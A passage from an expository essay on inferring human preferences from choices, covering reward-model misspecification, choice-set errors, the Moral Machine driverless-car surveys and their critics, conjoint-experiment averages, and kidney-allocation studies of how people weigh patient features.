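When the nearly indifferent shopper's inferred preference moves from 0.004 points for A to 0.004 points for B, Hong and colleagues count a negligible error of 0.008 points, but Skalse and Abate count the largest possible error because the order has reversed. Doubling every reward can be a large error by Hong and colleagues' measure but is no error by Skalse and Abate's, since the order stays the same. Skalse and Abate's measure is a better guide to how an assistant would act, but it scales losses by what is at stake, so it can make a trivial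 loss look total.

The two teams also ask for different guarantees. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function, so a single counterexample rules it out. They acknowledge that a method could fail this test and still work for most reward functions. Hong and colleagues average over the choices that a person with one particular reward function would make.

The saver fits both sets of theorems. Suppose the saver chooses erratically (β = 0.01) and takes the offer 52.5% of the time. With the right value for a dollar, the analyst's model would predict 47.5%. The difference is small (D is about 0.005), but c is only about 0.0025, because a 10-point advantage hardly affects such an erratic person. Hong and colleagues' bound therefore allows a squared error of about 4, which is the squared error the analyst makes by concluding that a dollar is worth −1 point instead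 of 1.

If the offer were $2,000 next year, the saver would be 910 points ahead, and the analyst's discount factor would give 870. The analyst would overestimate the value of a dollar by only about 5%. Small mistakes in the planner matter most when the options are nearly equal, so an analyst can reduce the risk by observing choices between options that differ more in value.

That works less well for rules of thumb, because raising the stakes can make the mistake bigger. The 4-2-1 weights already go wrong when a rival offer has three extra weeks of holiday. With ten extra weeks, they would give a near-zero chance of the job-seeker choosing the offer with a day at home, but the job-seeker would still choose it, so a guarantee about small modelling errors is little help.

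*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the link between behaviour and reward from data instead of assuming a planner. Like the version of Shah and colleagues' method in which some rewards are known, it depends on examples from people who choose much like the person the analyst wants to understand.

### Options the chooser never considered

An analyst can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper and larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

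The researchers tested mistakes like this with simulated people who had to cross grids containing lava. Each person considered a limited list of paths and chose the best one on it. A robot inferred the person's reward function using the wrong list. The table shows how much reward the robot lost on average compared with a robot using the right list. A negative number means the mistake helped.

| Did the person consider the best path? | Robot's list compared with the person's | Average reward lost |
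|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Each has paths the other lacks | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.228 |
| No | Each has paths the other lacks | 2.059 |

Mistakes about the list did little harm when the person had considered the best path, because the robot's assumption that the chosen path beat everything else was then correct. The median loss was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. The average loss of 2.059 comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points.

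In this kind of severe failure, the person knows of only two paths, both bad, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes they chose from a list that includes that path but otherwise contains only better ones. The chosen path looks like the worst on the list, so the robot infers that the person wants to walk a long way through lava.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural mistake. People may consider only paths that end at the goal, even when stopping short of it would avoid the lava. The robot's list included one extra path, which stopped short, and the robot lost 0.67 points as a result.

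They suggest giving the robot a long list to be safe. If the list includes everything the person considered, and the person considered at least two options, then it must contain something worse than the person's choice, so the robot can't mistake that choice for the worst option.

Satisficing weakens this protection. The sauce shopper stops at the first acceptable jar. Of the twelve jars, that could be the worst one they would accept, but the shop would record it as their favourite. Freedman and colleagues proved that mistakes about the list of options cancel out on average if the list is as likely to be too long as too short and the person would choose the same option from either. But a shop that assumes its customers compare all twelve jars can only err by making the list too long.

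Economists have looked for ways to infer which options a person considered. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes a test that Masatlioglu and colleagues proposed in 2012. It assumes that removing an option the person overlooked doesn't change which others they consider. If removing a jar the shopper didn't buy changes what they buy, they must have considered that jar and liked it less than the one they first chose. A satisficer who always looks along the shelf in the same order will never react this way, so the test can't show which jars they considered. If the shop closes the gap and another jar moves to eye level, the shopper may switch to it, and the test will wrongly count the missing jar as one they had considered.

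*Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) proposes a simpler solution, comparing only the options the person has chosen before. This gives reliable estimates however the person narrowed down the options, as long as they then choose among those left as the Boltzmann formula describes. The sauce shopper doesn't choose that way, so the method would still treat the effect of shelf position as taste.

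## What moral dilemma surveys measure

The sauce shopper overlooks jars that are on the shelf, but researchers may not offer survey respondents the option they want. Respondents then have to pick another, and an analyst may mistake that answer for what they value. Critics have raised this objection to surveys that ask whose lives a driverless car should save.

### The Moral Machine

The largest of these surveys is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid an accident. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The car can stay on course or swerve, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. For example, staying on course might kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while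 swerving might kill the car's three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). Visitors cannot choose to have the car toss a coin or ignore the victims' ages.

The dilemmas vary nine features. The possible victims may be humans or pets, young or old, male or female, fit or less fit, and of high or low social status. One group may be larger than the other, pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally, and the choice may be between pedestrians and the car's passengers. The ninth feature is whether the car stays on course or swerves.

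Because several features vary at once, the researchers used the average marginal component effect (AMCE) to separate their effects. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) introduced the AMCE for such surveys, which are called conjoint experiments. The AMCE of a feature is how much it changes the chance that people choose an option, averaged over the option's other features, the features of the alternative, and the respondents.

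For age, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) was 49 percentage points in favour of the young, which corresponds to sparing the young in about three out of four dilemmas that set them against the old. The other two especially strong effects favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Respondents also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly.

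### How a tie-breaker becomes a preference

An average marginal component effect (AMCE) does not show why people chose as they did. Suppose a respondent always spares the larger group. If the groups are the same size, they spare whoever is crossing legally. If the groups are equal in that respect too, they spare the women, but only because the survey requires a choice.

Suppose this respondent sees many dilemmas that each require choosing between a group of men and an equally large group of women. In half of these dilemmas, one group is breaking the law, equally often the men or the women. The respondent spares the law-abiding group, so women survive in 50% of these cases. In the other half, the respondent always spares the women. Overall, women survive 75% of the time and men 25%, an AMCE of 50 points. That is about as large as the Moral Machine's AMCE for age, yet the respondent may value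 men's and women's lives equally. Coffee got its weight in the job-seeker example in the same way.

The AMCE for gender also depends on the rest of the rule. If a second respondent breaks ties in the same way but does not care about jaywalking, women survive every time, and the AMCE doubles to 100 points. The two respondents seem to disagree about gender, although they disagree only about the law. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters according to their nine AMCEs, and some of the differences between clusters could have arisen in this way.

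Averaging over respondents hides further differences. An AMCE of 5 points in favour of women could mean that nearly everyone leans slightly towards saving women, or that one person in ten follows the first respondent's rule while the others break the same ties by flipping a coin.

### From dilemmas to utilities

Some researchers have used the Moral Machine to infer how much people value each kind of victim. In 2018, Richard Kim, one of the Moral Machine researchers, and several colleagues modelled the choices as the result of weighing utilities. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) did something similar in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, using 15.2 million decisions about an empty car that had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

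Their model assigns a utility to each type of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, and adds up the utilities on each side. It subtracts a penalty if saving that side requires the car to swerve, and another if that side is crossing illegally. The Boltzmann formula then turns the two totals into a probability.

This model correctly predicted 75.6% of the choices the researchers had held back, but it failed badly on dilemmas in which the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. In one such case, with 2,541 responses, the model predicted that about 70% would let the car hit the person, but only 30% did. In the model, the two penalties together outweighed the difference in utility between the person and the animal. Most respondents seem to have put the human first regardless of the other features, as someone following a lexicographic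 rule would.

The researchers added a fixed bonus for the human side in dilemmas between humans and animals, and bonuses for five other contrasts, such as young against old. These bonuses could change whom the car hits, but accuracy rose only to 76.0%, so an analyst who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice the improvement.

Agrawal and colleagues also found that people do not always add up victims one by one. If they did, adding a woman to each side of a choice between a girl and an old woman would make no difference. It made little difference when the girl was crossing legally, but when she was crossing illegally, people were less willing to save her side if an adult was with her. The researchers suggest that people excuse children for breaking the law but expect adults to know better. A follow-up experiment mostly confirmed the pattern.

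### Adding an option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can refuse to distinguish between victims. Their first study surveyed 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in Britain, in samples designed to resemble each country's population. Each question concerned a single feature of the victims, such as their sex. About half of the participants, chosen at random, had to say whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The rest could also choose to treat men's and women's lives equally.

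When forced to choose, 87.7% of people saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. People were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the groups should have held similar views. Even if everyone who rejected equal treatment wanted to save the women, about 87% of those who favoured equal treatment must have saved the women when forced to choose.

The two sides differed only in gender, so gender decided every answer. Most people broke the tie in the same direction, although they did not think gender should count. In the Moral Machine, where other features could decide instead, the effect of gender was weak. But if engineers programmed cars to save the side with the higher total utility, even a tiny weight on gender would decide which group the car hit whenever the two groups matched in all other respects.

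People may have chosen equal treatment partly because that option did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the equal-treatment option described a car that would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose equal treatment for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. This is some evidence that participants were not just picking the answer that sounded pleasant, because they rejected equal treatment where they thought a difference mattered.

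In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars they would allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. But this was another forced choice, and neither car matched the views of someone who wanted cars to protect children but ignore wealth. The result therefore does not show how many people would accept each personal feature on its own.

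### The Moral Machine team's reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agreed that the method can affect the results and that Moral Machine users could not explicitly ask for equality. But every dilemma varied at least two features, so people who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it and chosen by another feature. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared.

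This is a good argument about age, since an effect of 49 points is hard to explain if most people were trying to ignore age. It is less convincing for gender, where the effect was small enough to come from people who used gender only when they had no other reason to choose.

The reply also objected to the wording of the equality option. Researchers could just as accurately say that a car that treats people equally will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower on half of the questions in the second study, which used more neutral wording. The wording may not explain the whole drop, because the first study included British participants and matched its samples to the population, while the second used an online panel of Americans. Equal treatment by gender was overwhelmingly popular in both studies.

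The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data. After 13 decisions, users could open a page with a slider for each of the nine features. One end of the age slider stood for saving younger lives and the other for saving older ones, so a user who wanted equal treatment could put the slider in the middle. In all, 585,531 users moved at least one slider.

On the sliders, users clearly leaned towards saving humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally, which matched the strong preferences in their choices. The most common position was the middle for gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying on course, where their choices had shown only weak preferences. Social status was the only feature on which the two measures differed, as users had favoured people of high status in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the slider.

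### Where the sliders started

Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, which the site calculated from their earlier choices. A user who agreed with the estimate would leave the slider alone, but so would a user who did not care or wanted to finish quickly. All of these users would seem to confirm the estimate.

Awad and colleagues checked for this by looking only at sliders that users had moved, and found the same pattern. The number of users who moved a slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496 depending on the slider, so about two-thirds of users left at least one of the nine sliders where it started. The check does not remove every effect of the starting position, because people often adjust too little from a number they have just seen. Someone who moves a slider halfway to the middle is still on the side where it started. Users who moved a slider may also have had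 stronger views than those who did not.

The sliders therefore provide stronger evidence where they disagree with the choices than where they agree. Users whose choices suggested a preference for saving high-status people had to move the slider away from that estimate to give status no weight. The evidence that users support saving the young is weaker, because the sliders' starting positions already favored the young.

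The two teams' results on gender are closer than their exchange suggests. Awad and colleagues take the middle position as confirmation that the preference for sparing women is weak, while Bigman and Gray conclude that most people want no such preference. The difference matters mainly when everything else is equal, because a weak preference then decides whom the car hits.

### Ignoring who the victims are

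Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that people want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics should not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for hitting one person instead of another, such as gender, but does not replace them with other reasons. A car that has to hit someone could still choose at random, alternate between the two kinds of victim, or stay on course whoever is in the way.

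These rules can lead to very different results, even though neither depends on who the people are. If staying on course would kill three people and swerving would kill one, a car that chooses at random kills the three half of the time, while a car that always stays on course kills them every time.

The researchers asked 102 people about three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each dilemma appeared three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third option, so everyone answered nine questions.

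| Questions | Share of answers choosing the impartial rule |
|---|---|
| All nine | 68.1% |
| Rule: stay on course | 76.1% |
| Rule: choose at random | 67.0% |
| Rule: alternate | 61.1% |
| Dilemma: man or woman | 89.5% |
| Dilemma: doctor or homeless person | 73.5% |
| Dilemma: child or elderly person | 41.2% |

Staying on course was the most popular rule. Paulo and colleagues think it was popular because it avoids a deliberate decision to kill someone. That makes the result harder to interpret as support for impartiality, because someone who dislikes intervening may choose to stay on course without caring whether the rule is impartial.

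The 2025 survey differs most from earlier ones in its answers about age. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77.3% supported treating young and old equally, as did 61.1% in their second, compared with 41.2% for the impartial rules in the 2025 survey. That survey was small, but its wording may also have mattered, because it never asked directly whether cars should treat people equally. Support for ignoring gender stayed at roughly 90% or more across all three surveys. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that most people in these samples did not want cars to consider gender, but their answers about age depended heavily on the question.

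### Averages and majorities

Political scientists, who often use conjoint experiments to study how voters choose between candidates, have had a separate dispute about what AMCEs mean. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that a positive AMCE for a feature doesn't always mean that most voters prefer it, though many have interpreted it that way. *Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020) reproduces the paper's example of five voters and four candidates.

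| Voters | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters | Republican man | Republican woman | Democratic man | Democratic woman |
| Two voters | Democratic woman | Republican woman | Democratic man | Republican man |

Three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party. But if every candidate runs against every other, the women win 16 of the 30 votes and the men 14. Each candidate competes for 15 votes, five in each of three contests, so women win an average of 53.3% of the votes they compete for and men 46.7%. The AMCE for being a man is the difference, about −6.7 percentage points.

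All five voters follow a lexicographic rule. The first three decide by party and use gender only to break ties, so being a man raises a candidate's chance of winning each of their votes by 33 points. The other two decide by gender first, and being a man lowers that chance by 67 points with them. The AMCE averages these effects, so two people who put gender first can outweigh three who use it as a tie-breaker.

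In Imai's account, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues defend the AMCE as the average change a feature makes to a candidate's share of the vote. For elections, knowing this change can be more useful than knowing how many people prefer the feature. Most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate when everything else is equal, but if handedness never affects a vote, a campaign has little reason to care. Imai concludes that the two sides agree on what the AMCE measures and disagree only about when it is useful.

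Many researchers use the average marginal component effect (AMCE) to study something other than vote shares. Ganter, in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, reviewed 61 articles in six political science journals. Most were about people's preferences, and none was purely about the outcome of an election or another selection process. All but two still reported AMCEs or figures derived from them.

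The vote-share defence is hard to apply to the Moral Machine, since no election decides whom a car should hit. The AMCE for age describes how often visitors spared the young across the dilemmas the website generated. Imai warns that the mix of options affects an AMCE when features interact, and advises against making all combinations equally common without a good reason. The Moral Machine generated its dilemmas to explore nine features, and its designers say nobody knows how often real cars will face such choices.

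### How carefully people answer

Some respondents settle for a good-enough answer or stop paying attention. In their first study, Bigman and Gray excluded 647 of 2,999 people (22%) for failing at least one of three attention checks. One check asked participants whether their questions had included the option of treating people equally.

People who click at random reduce an AMCE but do not reverse it. If a fifth of respondents did so, an effect of 61 points among the rest would appear as 49. Shortcuts that many people share distort the average more, because they all shift it in the same direction.

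Ordinary carelessness by visitors can't explain a few of the Moral Machine results. Agrawal and colleagues found one dilemma in which over 99% of 649 responses were to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of responses were to kill the humans. The researchers treat the result as noise, but random variation among hundreds of independent visitors could hardly produce it. A prank, an automated script or a recording error seems more likely.

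Eye-tracking can show which information people use. At Duke University in 2019, 122 people each made 120 choices between imaginary presidential candidates, whose features were shown in a table, while a device recorded their eye movements. People looked at about 71% of the table's entries when there were two candidates with five features each, but only 45% when there were three candidates with eleven features each.

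The AMCEs changed much less. Strongly supporting gun control instead of strongly opposing it raised a candidate's chances by 52 percentage points in the simplest version and 46 in the most complicated. People also tended to look most at the features that best predicted their choices, although the median correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32.

This suggests that people skipped the features that mattered less to them, and that adding features to a survey does not necessarily ruin it. But this does not show that the AMCEs measure how much people value each feature. Someone who chose by gun control alone would look mostly at that row of the table and give stable answers, however many other rows the researchers added.

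### Two layers of preference

The Moral Machine dilemmas mixed status with other differences, which may explain why users favoured high-status victims in the dilemmas but not on the sliders. *Implicit Preferences* (Cunningham and de Quidt, 2022) develops a theory of how mixing features can affect choices. In its main example, a hiring manager chooses between a man and a woman. The manager chooses the woman when both have the same qualification, but chooses the man when one has an MBA and the other a PhD, regardless of who has which.

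No reward function can explain these choices, because they form a cycle. Cunningham and de Quidt say the manager has an explicit preference for women and an implicit preference for men. They define an implicit preference for a feature as one whose influence grows as the options differ in more other ways. In two existing datasets, they found evidence of implicit selfishness, implicit attitudes to risk and implicit racial discrimination.

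They suggest three possible causes. The manager may prefer men but follow a rule against choosing a man over an equally qualified woman. The manager may want to appear fair, and a choice reveals less about their view of gender when the candidates also differ in other ways. Or the manager may have an unconscious association in favour of men, which they can set aside only when the candidates differ in gender alone.

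This theory is one interpretation of the Moral Machine results, and the survey did not establish it. It would explain why people favoured an executive over a homeless person in a complicated accident but chose equality when they were asked openly about status, using a slider. Awad and colleagues lean towards a similar view, suggesting that the dilemmas may reveal an implicit bias that users would be unhappy to see cars act on.

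Bigman and Gray's forced-choice results weaken this interpretation. Their questions mentioned one feature at a time, so participants could see exactly what they were choosing between, yet the answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. Adding an option to treat everyone equally did change the answers. The lack of that option in the Moral Machine may therefore explain more of the gap than the mixing of features does.

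Researchers could test the theory with four forced choices. Two would vary only status, setting a male executive against a homeless man and a female executive against a homeless woman. The other two would vary both status and sex, setting a male executive against a homeless woman and a female executive against a homeless man. A respondent who saved the homeless person in the first two and the executive in the last two would have made circular choices like the hiring manager's. Tie-breaking alone could not produce this pattern, because someone who consistently broke ties in favour of the homeless would not switch to the executive in both of the last two choices.

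Even then, researchers would have to decide which preference to respect. If the respondent believes in the fairness rule they follow, a car should probably follow it too. But a respondent who only wants to look fair doesn't want equality itself. The same choices fit both explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here too.

### Whether public preferences should set the rules

Even a perfect survey would not settle how self-driving cars should behave. In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed prohibiting any distinction between victims based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the public's strong preference for saving children. They do not conclude that policymakers must follow the public, but they argue that those who give children no special status should be ready to explain why,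 and should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices children. To help policymakers prepare, the survey only has to predict how people will react.

Paulo and colleagues cite several writers, including Sven Nyholm and John Harris, who question whether ordinary people's preferences should inform such policies at all. That objection applies however good the survey is. Even if most people sincerely wanted cars to save the rich, after careful thought and with every option available, it could still be wrong to build such cars.

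Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine made people choose between black and white victims. The answers might reveal racial bias, but that would not mean that people wanted to share the road with racist cars. This objection is about measurement, because the survey would have misrepresented what people wanted. If a better survey found that most people did want racist cars, there would be no measurement error to correct, and the objection to building them would have to be moral.

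## Recovering the rule itself: kidney allocation studies

The Moral Machine recorded what people chose but not how they decided. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney when only one is available, and asked them to explain their choices aloud. Participants imagined they were on a hospital committee writing new allocation rules, and began by naming the facts about a patient that should count.

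Each participant then chose one patient from each of three pairs. The patients were described by six features: expected years of life gained, dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious past crimes. In one pair, the patients differed only on two features that the participant had just called relevant, with one feature favouring each patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone, and people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them. The participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

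### What people said they did

Half of the participants used a threshold or otherwise reshaped a feature. Three of them cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Four counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. The researchers had told everyone that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, so this threshold probably came from the interview.

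Eight people settled a hard choice by a single feature. One of them put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the patients were close on years. Another felt that the pluses and minuses cancelled out, so they chose whoever had waited longest. Four people gave the patients points. One of these four counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other, as in tallying, but then added that dependents and years of life should count for more.

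An interview can change the preferences it is supposed to uncover. As they talked, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered at all. One had said that working hours were irrelevant, then began using them as a sign of how good life would be after the transplant. Six were unsure of their decisions.

At the end, the researchers described five ways of deciding to the participants, including going with one's gut, following if-then rules, and adding up weighted features. Many participants said the weighted sum best described how they had decided, but they could say only which features mattered more, not how much more. Keswani and colleagues treat these answers with caution because participants often confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

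### A model with room for rules

Cousins and colleagues tried to recover such rules from choices alone. Their model has two stages. The person first edits each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", and then combines the edited features:

H(x1, x2) = σ(Σ h_i(x1_i) − Σ h_i(x2_i))

H is the probability that the person chooses patient 1 over patient 2, and x1_i is patient 1's value on feature i. The editing rule h_i turns that value into points. The model adds up each patient's points, and σ, an S-shaped function, converts the difference between the two totals into a probability. For the most common choice of σ, this is the Bradley–Terry model, with each patient's total as the reward.

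An ordinary linear model treats every editing rule as a straight line. Here the analyst learns each rule's shape from the person's choices. A threshold appears as a step, and a feature that the person ignores appears as a flat line.

Cousins and colleagues derive the formula from four axioms about how the person chooses. First, the order in which the two patients appear makes no difference. Second, the chance of choosing A over C depends only on the chance of choosing A over B and the chance of choosing B over C. Third, for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another patient over whom the person would choose the original patient with that probability. Fourth, if two features of a patient change at once, the effect depends only on the effects of changing each alone.

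Much depends on the axiom about A, B and C. In the Bradley–Terry version, someone who chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must choose A over C 88% of the time, because A scores one point above B and B scores one point above C, which puts A two points above C.

The axiom about changing two features is often too strict, since several interviewees said the importance of one feature depended on another. For instance, two people thought dependents mattered only if the children or the patient were young. Cousins and colleagues therefore also allow a version in which chosen "context" features can change the editing rules for the other features.

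### One simulated chooser and one real one

To check whether the method can find a known rule, the researchers simulated five choosers based on the interviews. One of them, DM1, gives a point to whichever patient would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. DM1 then adds random noise to the difference in points, so it chooses a patient who is one point ahead only 84% of the time.

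The two-stage model fitted to DM1's choices learned a step between having no dependents and having some, and a rise in points for waits of more than six years. It predicted 76% of held-back choices correctly. A logistic model (the Bradley–Terry model with straight-line editing rules) scored 74%, and a decision tree scored 68%. Neither showed the thresholds clearly.

The real data came from an earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which people compared 60 pairs of patients a day on ten days. Participant P4, who was not one of the interviewees, saw patients who differed in dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes. In all the models, dependents mattered a great deal to P4. In the two-stage model, going from no dependents to one also mattered much more than going from one to two, and extra decades of life counted only for patients without dependents.

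The logistic model missed both of these patterns, although it correctly predicted 76% of P4's held-back choices, compared with 78% for the two-stage model. Missing these patterns could matter to patients. If two parents needed the same kidney, an assistant using the logistic model would count extra decades of life in one parent's favour, while the two-stage model implies that P4 would not.

### What accuracy leaves undecided

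P4 was harder to predict than most people. The table shows average accuracy for everyone in the two real studies, each with their own model, and for the five simulated choosers.

| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) | Simulated choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

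The two-stage model was as accurate as the logistic model in Study One and one percentage point more accurate in Study Two. Each person in Study Two had about 100 held-back choices, so the difference was about one choice per person. Accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either model, though the two models describe the same people differently.

The two models nearly tied partly because few of the questions could separate them. Patients in Study One had zero, one or two dependents, each equally often. A threshold and a straight line disagree most clearly when one patient has one dependent and the other has two, which happens in only two pairs out of nine. In many of those pairs, the other features would determine the choice under either model.

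The analyst could ask more questions of that kind, but would first have to suspect a threshold. Software can choose each new question based on the answers so far, which often saves time, but it relies on a model of how the person chooses. In simulations for *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), the software did about as well as random questioning when its model was far from the chooser's real rule.

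The simulations show that the two-stage model can find thresholds when they exist. For real people, there was no known rule to check the model's results against. P4's learned rules are plausible and resemble what interviewees described, but the evidence for them comes from choices that the logistic model predicted almost as well.

### Can a sum of points express a strict order?

The two-stage model adds points, which someone following a lexicographic rule doesn't do, but points can still reproduce every choice that person makes if each feature has only a few possible values, as the 4-2-1 weights did for the job-seeker. In Study One, each of the four features had three levels, so it would be enough for each step up a level to be worth 27, 9, 3 and 1 points, from the most important feature to the least.

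Editing rules, unlike fixed weights, can also reproduce the job-seeker's refusal to give up a weekly day at home for any amount of holiday. For example, the day at home could be worth 2 points and the first extra week of holiday half a point, with each further week worth half as much as the one before. The extra weeks would always total less than 1 point, so no amount of holiday could outweigh the day at home.

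The points only imitate the job-seeker's rule. When two offers tie on working from home, the job-seeker always takes eleven weeks of holiday over ten. But the points suggest someone who hardly cares about the eleventh week, and with such a small difference the Bradley–Terry formula predicts almost a coin flip.

The same problem appears when the job-seeker makes mistakes. Suppose they take the wrong offer one time in twenty, however much better the right one is. They choose a day at home plus holiday over a day at home alone 95% of the time, and a day at home alone over neither perk 95% of the time. If they were adding points, they would choose both perks over neither 99.7% of the time, but they still do so only 95% of the time. A sum of points can therefore correctly predict which offer they usually choose and still be wrong about how often they choose it.

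Some rules can't be reproduced by any sum of points. Take the interviewee who looked at dependents only if the patients were close on years of life, and suppose "close" means within three years. Ann would gain 10 years and has two dependents, Bea would gain 12 and has one, and Cat would gain 14 and has none. Ann beats Bea and Bea beats Cat, because each pair is within three years and the patient with more dependents wins. But Cat beats Ann, because she would gain four more years, which is not close. No set of scores can produce all three results.

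Tallying causes trouble too. A tallier gives one point for having more dependents, whether the lead is one dependent or two. But if two dependents score one point more than one, and one scores one point more than none, then two must score two points more than none, when a tallier would give only one point. This may explain why a pure tallier was the only one of the five simulated choosers that the two-stage model did not predict better than the logistic model and the neural network did. The other four included two who followed lexicographic rules.

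### Response times and repeated questions

If choices don't show which rule a person used, response times might help. Someone who decides on the top feature alone should answer just as quickly when all the other features favour the other patient, while someone who weighs everything should slow down. Interviewees seemed to decide quickly when every feature they cared about favoured the same patient, which fits weighing better than a strict lexicographic rule. However, three choices per person are too few to show much.

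Cousins and colleagues included one model that uses response times. It assumes that evidence builds up until it tips the decision to one side. Its accuracy was 89% and 88% in the two real studies, no better than the logistic model's. This is weak evidence about whether response times can reveal rules, because this model also combined the features by adding them up with fixed weights.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated questions to test how reliable people's answers were. They gave people 60 pairs of kidney patients per session, for up to five sessions a few days apart. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered each time so that people would not recognise the pairs. The researchers analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

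People changed their answers to the repeated pairs about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted. A lexicographic chooser with a fixed rate of slips would be equally consistent on both kinds of pair, so that model probably does not describe most participants. But the result does not prove that they weighed every feature, since a person who hesitates between two rules would also be less consistent when the features conflict.

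The researchers also fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models tended to agree, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some disagreement is inevitable when an analyst estimates eight weights from 60 answers, even if the person has not changed. This estimation error would also help explain why people with inconsistent answers tended to have inconsistent models.

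Many of the more consistent participants gradually relied on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have grown tired and fallen back on the feature they cared about most, in which case their early answers are the better guide to what they value. Or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case their later answers are better. The researchers conclude that it is impossible to tell which explanation is right from people's choices alone, even with choices from several sessions.

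The less consistent participants mostly kept using many features, and 153 of them also shifted the importance of those features from session to session. Models trained on these people's own answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher than models of the 147 steadiest participants. For three of the four training sessions, the errors also grew as time passed. An analyst who treated all this as random error would miss any real change of mind, but an analyst who always trusted the latest answer would sometimes mistake the effects of fatigue for such a change.

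### What people can report about their own choices

An analyst could also ask people how they decided. Psychologists have long doubted such reports, and one influential view is that people mostly invent explanations afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested that view with choices between homes to rent and between films. In three experiments with 300 people each, participants made 100 choices between options with nine features. They then reported how much they had cared about each feature and whether they had used each of three shortcuts: deciding on a single feature, giving equal weight to all the features they considered, or noting only which option was ahead on each feature.

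The researchers compared these reports with the weights and shortcuts that best explained each person's choices. By this measure, only about 40% of participants weighed the features in full without any of the shortcuts.

| | Homes, fixed questions | Homes, random questions | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Share who reported the right combination of shortcuts | 35% | 36% | 47% |
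| Share expected from guessing | 17% | 17% | 17% |

People knew which features had mattered to them much better than they knew how they had combined them. Many had an easy task, since about half of those choosing homes had used a single feature, and most could name it. But without these people, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. A group of 147 decision researchers had predicted an average correlation of only 0.44 for homes, but their average prediction for shortcuts, 36%, was almost exactly right.

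Participants might have inferred their own methods from remembered choices, so the researchers showed each person's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger for accurate guesses. The strangers' guesses about weights had an average correlation of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers' own. The strangers were also worse at identifying the shortcuts. People's reports therefore contain information that an observer can't easily get from their choices, and an analyst of kidney decisions needs that information.

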